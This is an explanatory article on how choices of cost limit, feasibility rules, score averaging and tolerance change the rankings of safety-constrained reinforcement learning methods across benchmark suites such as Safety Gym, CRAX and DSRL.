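# How evaluation choices change the ranking of safety-constrained learning methods

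## What is compared when a method must be both good and safe

Safety-constrained learning trains a system to do well at a task while keeping a measured harm, such as collisions, under a set limit. Researchers developed it mainly for simulated robots and vehicles and now also apply it to language models. They compare methods on shared suites of tasks, where each method gets one score for the task and one for harm. To rank the methods, an evaluator has to decide where to set the limit, how strictly to enforce it, how to scale and average the scores, and how many times to repeat the training, and these decisions can change which method comes first.

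Most of the methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that picks the action, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. A policy's return is the total reward it collects in an episode (one run of the task from start to end), averaged over episodes.

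Training a policy only to maximize reward does not encourage safety unless the reward includes it. In *CRAX*, a recent test suite, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plot single episodes of a simulated robot that earns reward for reaching goals in an arena with hazard zones. A policy trained on reward alone drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. One trained under a safety limit avoided most of the hazards and still reached 31.

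### The constrained decision process

The usual mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a second signal to the reward, the cost, which counts unsafe events, and it asks for the policy with the highest return among those whose cost stays within a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

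Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The functions $r$ and $c$ give the reward and cost at each step. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that $\pi$ produces, which differ because starting positions, movements and the policy's choices all involve chance. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ is the expected cost. $d$ is the cost limit, which papers also call a threshold, budget or bound. A policy with $J_c(\pi)\le d$ is feasible. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

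Evaluators measure something slightly different from this definition. Tomilin and colleagues train with $\gamma=0.99$, so a collision at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start, but they report undiscounted totals and compare those with the limit. Their definition also requires the limit to hold from every starting state, while their score is an average over 128 episodes. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) avoids the first mismatch by defining the problem without a discount. From here on, return and cost mean undiscounted totals.

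Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that meets it can still have very bad episodes. In training data that *Saute RL* (2022) reports for a driving task, one method had an average cost of 16.75, which would meet a limit of 25, yet a tenth of its episodes had a cost of 53 or more. Researchers have proposed stricter constraints, such as limits on the probability of a bad episode or on the average cost of the worst episodes, but the limit on average cost remains the most common in published comparisons.

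### Turning the limit into a penalty

A simpler method is to subtract cost from reward at a fixed weight and train as usual. Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot tell in advance which weight will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a weight gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the agent from learning anything. The results in *CRAX* support this objection. With a weight of 1 and a cost limit of 25, the fixed penalty was more cautious than necessary on the easiest version of a task called Point Goal, where the average cost was 10.2, but failed to keep the cost within the limit on the easiest version of Point Push, where the average was 150.8.

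A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that training adjusts by itself. Write $\lambda\ge 0$ for the multiplier and consider

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[\,J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\,\big].$$

If a policy breaks the limit, $J_c(\pi)-d$ is positive, and increasing $\lambda$ can make the expression arbitrarily low, so that policy cannot be the maximum. For a policy that keeps the limit, the expression is lowest at $\lambda=0$, where it equals the policy's return. The solution is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return.

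In practice the algorithm alternates. It improves the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, measures the average cost, and then moves the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The designer chooses the cost limit $d$, which can be interpreted in terms of unsafe events, and training searches for the matching weight $\lambda$. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ reacts. With $\eta=0.01$ and $d=25$, a measured cost of 40 raises $\lambda$ by 0.15, and a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.10. Because $\lambda$ sums past violations, it lags behind the cost and stays high for a while after the cost has fallen. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the oscillation and overshoot in such training to this update.

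Developers can fine-tune language models under the same kind of constraint. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), one learned model scores how helpful an answer is and another scores how harmful it is. Training raises helpfulness while a multiplier keeps the average harm score under a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) both write this objective in much the same form as above, with a single answer in place of an episode.

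### The methods

Nine methods recur in the published comparisons.

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), trains on reward alone and clips its objective to discourage large changes to the policy. It shows roughly what a task yields when cost does not matter.
- PPOCost, which *HASARD* (2025) introduced, is PPO with cost subtracted from reward at a fixed weight.
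- PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with the self-adjusting multiplier.
- PID-Lagrangian, the proposal of Stooke and colleagues, sets the multiplier from the present violation and its rate of change as well as the running sum, which damps the swings.
- P3O, from *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replaces the constraint with a penalty term. In the CRAX version the penalty weight grows by a tenth at a time while the policy breaks the limit.
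- FOCOPS, from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), works out the best limit-respecting update without regard to what the network can represent, then fits the network to it.
- CRPO, from *CRPO* (2020), has no multiplier. It takes a step that raises reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step that lowers cost when it is not.
- Sauté, from *Saute RL*, adds the remaining cost budget to what the agent observes. It aims to keep almost every episode under the limit, a stricter goal than a low average.
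- CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), solves a small constrained problem at each update and so computes its penalty afresh every time. It relies on approximations, and Ray and colleagues blame these for its breaking the limit on virtually all of their tasks.

PPO and PPOCost do not use the limit $d$, so changing it does not change their policies. The other seven methods take the limit as an input. A table of averages is not well suited to Sauté, which guards against bad single episodes. It may stay well below the limit on average, and it gets no credit for the bad episodes it prevented.

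### The test suites

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released at OpenAI in 2019, set the pattern for later benchmarks. It has three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) and three tasks: reach a goal, press a button and push a box. Eighteen environments contain hazards, and nine have none so that researchers can debug task learning separately. By default, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The suite prescribes no limit on total cost, but Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode in their experiments, which allows unsafe behavior in 2.5% of steps. That limit remains in use, including in CRAX.

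Two suites are based directly on Safety Gym. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) offers 16 environments on PyBullet, a free physics engine. A survey, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), describes the suite as a variant of Safety Gym. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the original after the software connecting it to its physics engine stopped receiving updates. It kept the three robots, and among its additions are tasks that reward the robot for moving fast but also assign a cost based on its speed.

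Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built DSRL on both successors and the driving simulator MetaDrive. An offline method learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes, without trying actions itself. DSRL supplies more than 75,000 of these episodes across 38 tasks, collected from agents trained at a range of cost limits.

CRAX, from 2026, runs the simulation on graphics processors and trains many times faster. Its navigation and speed tasks are based on Safety-Gymnasium, and its four other task families are new. It covers every method in the list except CPO. Tomilin and colleagues made the navigation tasks harder than the originals by adding denser hazards, and they warn that scores on them are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium scores. A shared task name is therefore weak evidence that two papers describe the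 same experiment. On one speed task, they aligned the two suites closely and trained PPO-Lagrangian on both. Both runs reached a return near 3,000 with cost hovering around 25, but the CRAX run took about half as many steps.

### Why two numbers do not give one order

Suppose three methods have finished training on the same task.

| Method | Return | Cost | Feasible at limit 15 | Feasible at limit 25 | Feasible at limit 30 |
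|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | no | yes | yes |
| B | 35 | 27 | no | no | yes |
| C | 25 | 10 | yes | yes | yes |

With the same measurements, changing only the cost limit changes which method ranks first. C is the best feasible method for any limit from 10 up to just under 20, A from 20 up to just under 27, and B from 27 upward. Below 10, no method is feasible. No method here beats another on both return and cost, so all three lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of results where neither return nor cost can improve without the other getting worse.

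Scoring each method by return minus a weight times cost does not solve this problem. B ranks first if the weight is below about 0.59, and C ranks first if it is above that. A never ranks first, although it is the right choice for anyone whose cost limit is 25. Using a fixed weight can therefore favor a different method than using a cost limit.

The example simplifies by treating each method as a single point. In practice, researchers retrain a method for each limit. Tomilin and colleagues did this with PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and Liu and colleagues did it with every offline method at three limits per dataset. If B were retrained for a limit of 15, its cost would probably fall and it would lose some return, but it might still beat C. Each method then traces a curve of return against limit, and the order changes only where two curves cross. PPO and PPOCost ignore $d$, so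 they remain single points unless someone changes the penalty weight.

### Feasibility first, then return

Most evaluators rank methods in two stages, first by safety and then by return. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraints below every agent that satisfies them, then order the feasible agents by return. Liu and colleagues also put safety compliance ahead of reward and highlight the best return only among safe agents. Tomilin and colleagues credit a method with a win on a task if it has the highest return among the methods under the safety limit.

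The rule used to compare methods can nearly reverse their ranking. These Safety Gym averages, published by Ray and colleagues, cover 18 tasks with three training runs each. All figures are relative to unconstrained PPO, and violation is the average cost above the limit. TRPO is an older, related algorithm.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
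| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

Ranked by return, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian come last. Ranked by feasibility, they come first if violations of about 2% count as close enough to zero, and CPO falls below them despite having more than twice their return. Ray and colleagues compare feasible agents on both return and cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. To rank higher, an agent must be at least as good on both measures. Neither Lagrangian method ranks above the other under this rule, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the better return and PPO-Lagrangian has the better cost rate. Later suites mostly dropped the cost rate from the ranking, which gives a clearer order but leaves out the harm done during learning.

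The argument for putting feasibility first is that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point. Ray and colleagues argue that once a system meets the requirement, lowering the cost further doesn't make it meaningfully safer, so a cost of 10 should not rank above a cost of 20 when the limit is 25. This is persuasive when the limit comes from a real requirement, but less so when experimenters picked a round number, because the rule also ignores how much return a method gave up to meet the limit. On the six Doggo tasks, for example, PPO-Lagrangian learned next to nothing and had a relative return of 0.0. It still ranks above CPO, which had a relative return of 0.552, because PPO-Lagrangian had almost no violation and CPO exceeded the limit.

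## Choosing the cost limits

Many researchers reuse Safety Gym's cost limit of 25 on other tasks, where it can be much stricter or looser. On some tasks no current method can meet it and still do anything useful, and on others even a method that ignores cost stays below it. Between these extremes the limit constrains behaviour, but which method ranks first often depends on the limit chosen.

### The best method often changes with the limit

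*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) tested this on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), the Point robot has to avoid hazards or forbidden areas. In four velocity tasks, a simulated walker or runner (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant) earns reward for moving forward fast and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. Every run used PPO with a penalty on cost, and only the method of setting the multiplier $\lambda$ differed.

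They began by tracing the trade-off between return and cost. For each task they held $\lambda$ fixed at 25 values between 0.1 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and trained ten times at each value. Plotting average return against average cost gives an empirical Pareto frontier. They then compared three ways of choosing the multiplier:

- a fixed value, taken from the sweep at the point where cost crosses the limit
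- PPO-Lagrangian
- PID-Lagrangian

Each method was trained at two limits per task (10 and 25 for navigation, 25 and 400 for velocity), again with ten runs. That makes 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. The scores are averages over the last 5% of training.

| Task | Best feasible method at the stricter limit | Best feasible method at the looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | fixed | PID-Lagrangian |
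| Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | none |
| Button | PPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian |
| Push | PPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian |
| Hopper | PPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian |
| Walker2d | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
| HalfCheetah | PID-Lagrangian | fixed |
| Ant | PID-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |

The winner changes between the two limits in six of the eight tasks. Walker2d has the same winner at both, and Goal has no winner at its looser limit of 25 because all three methods ended above it, two of them by about half a unit. An evaluator who tested only the stricter limits would recommend PPO-Lagrangian, which wins five of the eight tasks, while one who tested only the looser limits would recommend PID-Lagrangian, which wins four of the seven tasks that have a winner.

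The means and standard deviations for three of the tasks show how reliable these changes are. An asterisk marks an average cost above the limit.

| Task and limit | Measure | Fixed | PPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | return | 43.42 ± 3.35 | 42.43 ± 5.25 | 41.30 ± 5.06 |
| | cost | 3.91 ± 2.60 | 9.61 ± 2.43 | 4.10 ± 4.02 |
| Circle, 25 | return | 45.16 ± 1.06 | 41.80 ± 10.25 | 46.10 ± 0.96 |
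| | cost | 4.75 ± 3.93 | 19.94 ± 7.73 | 23.37 ± 6.63 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | return | 2,862 ± 67 | 2,746 ± 541 | 2,965 ± 87 |
| | cost | 4.82 ± 2.95 | 22.26 ± 15.09 | 16.76 ± 28.28 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | return | 4,089 ± 1,972 | 2,940 ± 534 | 3,366 ± 818 |
| | cost | 284 ± 428 | 315 ± 191 | 387 ± 62 |
| Ant, 25 | return | −2,602 ± 6,697 | 3,387 ± 23 | 3,332 ± 73 |
| | cost | 0.52 ± 0.95 | 27.75 ± 4.96* | 18.60 ± 7.60 |
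| Ant, 400 | return | 4,023 ± 982 | 2,727 ± 1,055 | 2,204 ± 4,392 |
| | cost | 506 ± 296* | 323 ± 163 | 377 ± 132 |

On Circle, every method is feasible at both limits, so the ranking changes only because of differences in return. At the limit of 10, the fixed multiplier leads PPO-Lagrangian by one point, well within the noise. At 25, PID-Lagrangian leads the fixed multiplier by 0.94, which is probably a real difference because it is about two standard errors with ten runs each. The fixed multiplier's cost at this limit was only 4.75, even though the sweep had indicated that its value would bring the cost to 25.

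On HalfCheetah, PID-Lagrangian leads by about three standard errors at a limit of 25. The fixed multiplier's lead at 400 is much larger in points, at 723, but is only about one standard error. At least one of the fixed multiplier's ten runs also broke the limit. Their mean cost was 284 and costs cannot be negative, so if every run had stayed within 400, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 191. The reported deviation is 428. The same arithmetic shows that at least one PID-Lagrangian run broke the limit of 25, so a user would have to reject at least one run from each winner.

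Ant is the weakest case. At the limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian has a higher return than PID-Lagrangian but loses because its cost exceeds the limit by 2.75. At 400, PPO-Lagrangian wins by 523 points, roughly a third of a standard error. Both methods also have a lower average return at 400 than at 25. Every policy allowed at 25 is also allowed at 400, so the looser limit cannot cause that drop by itself, and some runs must have trained badly.

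The change of winner in six of the seven tasks is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the three methods were equally good and each winner were random, the winner would still change in two thirds of the tasks on average, and in six or more of the seven about a quarter of the time. The results show that a ranking from one cost limit is unlikely to hold at another, whether because of the limit or because of noise, but they do not establish that each method has its own range of suitable limits.

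PID-Lagrangian may also have done poorly at strict limits because its controller gains were too small. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term, so the controller did not respond to the cost's rate of change. On Goal with a limit of 10, it finished with a cost of 27.47. If the controller updates once per batch of 20,000 steps, it makes 1,750 updates in a run. Exceeding the limit by a steady 17 would then raise the multiplier by only about 3, short of the 4.67 needed according to the sweep. With larger gains, PID-Lagrangian might have met the limit and changed which method won.

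### What the slope of the frontier measures

Spoor and colleagues propose using the frontier to judge how restrictive a cost limit is, because the limit's numerical value alone does not show this. The frontier $R(C)$ gives the highest return available at average cost $C$, and its slope $dR/dC$ is the additional return per extra unit of allowed cost. A limit is restrictive where the frontier is steep, because tightening it slightly sacrifices a lot of return, whereas the same tightening sacrifices almost none where the frontier is flat.

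The slope of the frontier also explains why one penalty multiplier $\lambda$ does not suit every task. A policy that maximises $R(C)-\lambda C$ satisfies $dR/dC=\lambda$, so a steeper frontier needs a larger multiplier to keep cost at the same level. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the training gradients so that a multiplier of 1 gives return and cost equal influence on every task. Even so, the multiplier that matched a cost limit of 25 ranged from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button.

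PPO-Lagrangian's results give a rough estimate of how much return rises with cost. On Goal, return rose from 6.62 to 22.83 as cost rose from 9.06 to 25.52, or about 0.98 points per unit of cost. On Walker2d, return rose from 3,128 to 3,400 as cost rose from 23 to 382, or about 0.76 points per unit. These slopes are similar, but the cost limit is more restrictive on Goal, where the extra cost more than tripled the return. On Walker2d, a seventeenfold increase in cost raised the return by 9%.

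Slopes therefore need a common scale before anyone compares them across tasks. Multiplying every reward by ten would make a frontier ten times steeper without making the limit more restrictive. Spoor and colleagues note that the velocity tasks have steeper frontiers because their returns and costs are on a different scale, so the steepness does not support their conclusion that these tasks are more restrictive. Comparing slopes within one task is sound, and an evaluator needs only that comparison to choose limits.

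The frontiers have different shapes. Circle's is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. Button's rises at a fairly constant rate. Hopper's is steep below 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

The last of these shapes, Hopper's, cannot be the true frontier, because the best achievable frontier never falls below a straight line joining two of its points. Choosing at random between two policies at the start of each episode gives an average return and cost on the line between theirs, with the probabilities setting where on the line it falls. Better policies than the ones training found must therefore exist somewhere in the flat middle of Hopper's frontier, so an empirical frontier depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

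From these curves Spoor and colleagues recommend at least one limit in a steep region and one in a flatter region of each task:

| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20, 150 |
| Goal | 15, 40 |
| Button | 50, 150 |
| Push | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5, 400 |

None of these 17 combinations of task and limit uses the customary limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues compared methods on only five of them (Push at 10 and the four velocity tasks at 400), so it is an open question which multiplier rule performs best on the other twelve.

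In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found a similar bend in the trade-off between return and cost. When they retrained PPO-Lagrangian at three limits, its cost followed the limit on every task. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised return. They varied the limit for only one method, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking changes.

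### Limits that test nothing

A limit is binding if a method trained without any constraint would break it. If the limit is not binding, the constrained problem has the same solution as the unconstrained one, and any difference between methods comes from how well they learn the task.

Two of the eight CRAX tasks have this problem at the lowest difficulty level. In Humanoid Height, a humanoid robot must move forward under a low ceiling, and in Walker Pathway, a two-legged walker must avoid stepping in hazard zones. The cost limit is 25 in both. Unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 20.2 on Humanoid Height and 15.0 on Walker Pathway. It also stayed under the limit at the second level of Walker Pathway, with 21.8.

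| Method | Humanoid Height, level 1: return | Cost | Walker Pathway, level 2: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,230 | 20.2 | 10,434 | 21.8 |
| Sauté | 4,848 | 17.3 | 6,979 | 19.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,793 | 6.4 | 6,823 | 20.0 |
| P3O | 2,329 | 6.9 | 7,461 | 19.2 |

PPO has the highest return among feasible methods on both of these tasks, so it has two wins in the CRAX summary. PPO-Lagrangian also has two wins over all 24 combinations of task and level. A reader who looked only at wins could conclude that PPO, which has no safety mechanism, is as good at safe learning as PPO-Lagrangian, the most common safe method. Leaving out the three combinations on which PPO meets the limit removes both of PPO's wins and one of P3O's eight, but neither of PPO-Lagrangian's.

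A non-binding limit can still show that a method is needlessly cautious. In these experiments, PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier starts at zero, and Tomilin and colleagues report that the method's cost never exceeded the limit on Humanoid Height during training. Under the update rule, the multiplier should therefore have stayed at zero and the method should have behaved like PPO, but its return was about half of PPO's. One possible explanation is that the training code compares cost per step with the limit divided by the full episode length. If the robot falls after 200 of the 1,000 steps with a total cost of 10, the episode is well within the limit of 25, but its cost per step is twice what the code allows. Tomilin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

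Whether a limit binds also depends on the learner. On the same level of Humanoid Height, SAC (soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience) exceeded 25 when trained without a constraint. PPO stayed below 25 only because of the behaviour it had learned. A limit that does not bind for a weak baseline may bind for a better policy, so the check needs a baseline at least as capable as the methods being compared.

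### Limits that are too tight

At the other extreme, a limit can be so low that no method does the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) compared their method, PbCRL, with two earlier ones, RLSF and PPO-BT. All three have to infer what is unsafe from judgements about which of two episodes is safer. PPO-Lagrangian, which is given the true costs, served as a reference. In the main experiments, they set the limit separately for each Safety-Gymnasium task, with 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They then repeated the comparison with a limit of 20 for every task.

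| Method | Push, limit 35: return (cost) | Push, limit 20: return (cost) | Button, limit 40: return (cost) | Button, limit 20: return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.77 (36.17) | 1.81 (19.82) | 8.96 (38.25) | 2.62 (18.50) |
| PbCRL | 3.20 (34.86) | 1.77 (20.66) | 8.73 (37.51) | 1.78 (19.10) |
| RLSF | 1.07 (20.05) | 0.73 (14.42) | −2.01 (4.26) | −2.73 (3.37) |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 (41.85) | 1.90 (28.21) | 9.01 (50.78) | 1.97 (25.72) |

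Returns fall for every method. On Button, returns for the three methods that had learned the task drop from around 9 to between 1.8 and 2.6. Li and colleagues conclude that a uniform limit makes the methods indistinguishable. That is a little too strong, since RLSF still does clearly worse than the other three on Button. The differences among those three are now too small to interpret without the deviations, which Li and colleagues do not give for this experiment.

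Changing the cost limit also affects the paper's own claim. On Push with a limit of 35, PbCRL has the best return among feasible methods. With a limit of 20, its cost is slightly too high, so PPO-Lagrangian ranks first under a strict rule. Of the three methods that have to infer the constraint, only RLSF remains feasible at 20.

Li and colleagues argue that a uniform limit is uninformative because it doesn't constrain methods on simple tasks and can't be met on complex ones. Their results support the claim about complex tasks better than the claim about simple ones. When they raised the limit from 5 to 20 on the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's return rose by 7% on HalfCheetah, 6% on Humanoid and less than 1% on Walker2d, so the frontier is flat in this range. But the costs settled between 19.5 and 20.8, close to the new limit, so the limit still constrained the methods. A loose limit that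 still binds can show whether a method uses its allowance, which a non-binding limit cannot.

Choosing limits task by task is reasonable, but it also lets the experimenter favour a method, intentionally or not. Li and colleagues explain that their limits scale with difficulty, but they do not publish frontiers that would show why Push should get 35 and Button 40. A stated rule for setting the limits would remove the doubt about whether they favour a method.

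In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of limits on a much harder control problem, training simulated robot hands to play the piano. For a task in which four hands play a piece under a limit on excessive motor power, they trained CPO and CUP (conservative update policy, a 2022 method) at limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, with three runs of five million steps for each combination of method and limit. They measured playing by the F1 score, which is high only if the hands press most of the right keys and few wrong ones.

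CPO's results fit the theory, with lower return and F1 scores at the two stricter limits than at the two looser ones. Loosening CUP's limit, however, brought no consistent gain, and its F1 score was lowest at 144. As with Ant, a looser limit cannot make the best available policy worse, so CUP's pattern must come from the algorithm or from chance, and three runs are too few to tell which. At 4.32, both methods finished above the limit. Xu and colleagues describe this requirement as difficult to satisfy within five million steps. They are right to specify the training length, because a method that cannot meet a limit in a short run may meet it in a longer one.

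### Different limits on the same data

Published results for offline methods are hard to compare when their cost limits differ, even if the training data and task names are the same. Published comparisons on the DSRL datasets use limits of 10, 20 and 40 on some tasks and 20, 40 and 80 on others, while *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) uses 5 and 10. A policy with an average cost of 15 is feasible at two of the limits in the first set, all three in the second, and neither of those in the 2024 paper.

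Liu and colleagues use three cost limits per dataset so that a method can't do well just because it suits one of them. They divide each measured cost by its limit, average the three ratios, and count the method as safe if the average is below 1. Using three limits is better than using one, but a method can exceed the strictest limit and still count as safe.

Their simplest baseline makes this easy to see. BC-All imitates all the recorded episodes, safe and unsafe, and ignores the limit, so its expected cost $C$ is the same at all three. With limits of 20, 40 and 80 its average ratio is

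$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{20}+\frac{C}{40}+\frac{C}{80}\right)=\frac{C}{34.3}.$$

BC-All therefore counts as safe with any cost up to 34.3, even though one of the limits is 20. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, the cut-off would be 17.1.

This can decide a ranking. On the task CarPush2, BC-All has an average ratio of 0.90 and a scaled return of 0.14. Only one other method out of seven has an average ratio below 1. That is BC-Safe, which imitates only the episodes that meet the limit and has a return of 0.05. BC-All is therefore the best feasible method on this task. With limits of 20, 40 and 80, a ratio of 0.90 corresponds to a cost of about 31:

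| Limit | BC-All's cost divided by the limit | Feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | no |
| 20 | 1.5 | no |
| 40 | 0.77 | yes |
| 80 | 0.39 | yes |
| Average over 20, 40 and 80 | 0.90 | yes |

At a single limit of 5, 10 or 20, BC-All would be infeasible and would no longer win. The other six methods' results cannot be converted to a new limit in the same way, because their policies change with the limit. Even BC-Safe trains on different data at each limit, since a stricter limit leaves fewer episodes to imitate. Anyone who wants the ranking at 5 or 10 therefore has to run the methods again, because results at 20, 40 and 80 are not enough to predict it.

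The remedy is to publish the results at each cost limit next to the average. A method that is feasible at limits of 40 and 80 but not at 20 is a good choice for some users and unacceptable for others, and users cannot tell from an average of 0.90 which group they are in.

### One policy for every limit

A few methods train one policy that takes the cost limit as an input, rather than training again for each new limit. The one in DSRL is the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that predicts the next action from its observations, a target return and a target cost. The user can change both targets after training. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that only sequence models of this kind could adapt effectively to new limits without substantial retraining.

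Comparing such a policy with methods that retrain for each limit is fair for a user who has one known limit and wants the best policy for it, because how each method produces that policy doesn't matter. If anything, the conditioned policy is at a disadvantage, because one network has to cover the whole range of limits. But for a user whose limit may change after deployment, a table of returns leaves out the conditioned policy's main advantage, which is that it can switch limits without retraining. With three limits and three training runs for each, a retrained method needs nine runs per task, while the conditioned policy needs three.

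The comparison becomes unfair if only one method's target may be adjusted. Suppose the limit is 20 and the conditioned policy, given a target of 20, produces a cost of 24. Its developers can lower the target to 15, which may bring the cost just under 20 without retraining. Developers of a retrained method can also lower its limit to 15, but each attempt takes another full training run. Li and colleagues tried this with PPO-BT on Goal, keeping the true limit at 20 and lowering the training limit to 18, 15 and 10. The measured cost fell, but the trade-off with return remained worse than PbCRL's. Developers can thus tune the limit a method trains on, so an evaluator should either allow every method the same number of adjustments or allow none.

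Two further differences affect how much the results can be trusted. A conditioned policy's three scores come from the same network, so one bad training run lowers all of them, whereas a bad run of a retrained method affects the score at only one limit. A conditioned policy may also do well only at limits that its data cover. DSRL includes a filter that removes recorded episodes within a chosen range of costs. Training on the filtered data and testing at a limit inside the removed range would show whether the policy has learned to trade return for cost in general or mainly reproduces the trade-offs it has seen.

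### A procedure for setting the limits

The following steps avoid most of these problems.

1. **Train without a constraint.** Use the same algorithm, network and training length as in the main comparison, and record the average cost on each task. Any limit above that cost is not binding. If a second algorithm is available, run it too, since SAC broke a limit on Humanoid Height that PPO kept.

2. **Trace the frontier.** Train with a range of fixed multipliers and plot return against cost. Spoor and colleagues spent 2,000 of their 2,480 runs on this, or 250 per task. Eight multipliers with three runs each would need 24 per task, which gives a rougher curve but may be enough to find where it bends. The curve belongs partly to the algorithm. In a preliminary test on Circle, Spoor and colleagues got a differently shaped frontier from SAC, with less return for the same cost than PPO.

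3. **Find the lowest workable cost.** Look for the point on the frontier below which the agent no longer does the task, for example because it hardly ever reaches a goal. Limits below this point mostly measure which method fails least. They are worth including only if the application really requires them, or if the aim is to show that the requirement is still out of reach.

4. **Pick at least two limits between these bounds.** One should lie where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. At the steep one, small differences in how closely a method follows the limit have large effects on return. At the flatter one, methods that are more cautious than they need to be stand out. If a real safety requirement exists, it should be among the limits whatever the slope there.

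5. **Fix the limits before training the methods to be compared.** The frontier should come from a reference method, and the limits should not move once results for the new method are in. On six of the seven tasks with a winner at both limits, Spoor and colleagues could have named a different best method by reporting only one of their two limits.

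## Deciding whether a result counts as safe

On the easiest level of Point Goal in CRAX, FOCOPS reached a return of 37.2 with an average cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian reached 34.3 with an average cost of 24.9. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe only if its cost is below 25, so PPO-Lagrangian wins the level, even though FOCOPS had 8% more return and its cost was only 0.2 higher.

A gap of 0.2 is far smaller than the variation between training runs. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval on Point Goal extends about 5% either side of the average, or about 1.25 for a cost near 25. With that much noise, a method with a true average cost of 24.9 would pass in about 57% of repeated experiments, and one with a true average of 25.1 would pass in about 43%. In a separate set of three-run experiments in the same paper, FOCOPS passed with a cost of 24.8 after 300 million steps but failed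 with a cost of 25.0 after 500 million, with its settings unchanged.

Such near misses are common. When a limit binds, the best policy usually incurs as much cost as the limit allows, so a method that works well should finish close to 25, and noise can put the measured cost on either side. Five methods (PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO) have a total of 60 results on Point Goal, Point Push, Point Circle and Reacher Reach, a task for a two-link robot arm. In 33 of these results, the average cost is within 1 of the limit, with 20 passing and 13 failing.

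### Scoring CRAX with a tolerance

An evaluator can accept results slightly above the limit. The table below shows the number of wins across all 24 combinations of task and level, with tolerances of 0%, 10% and 20%.

| Average cost that passes | P3O | FOCOPS | CRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 (published rule) | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Up to 27.5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
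| Up to 30.0 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

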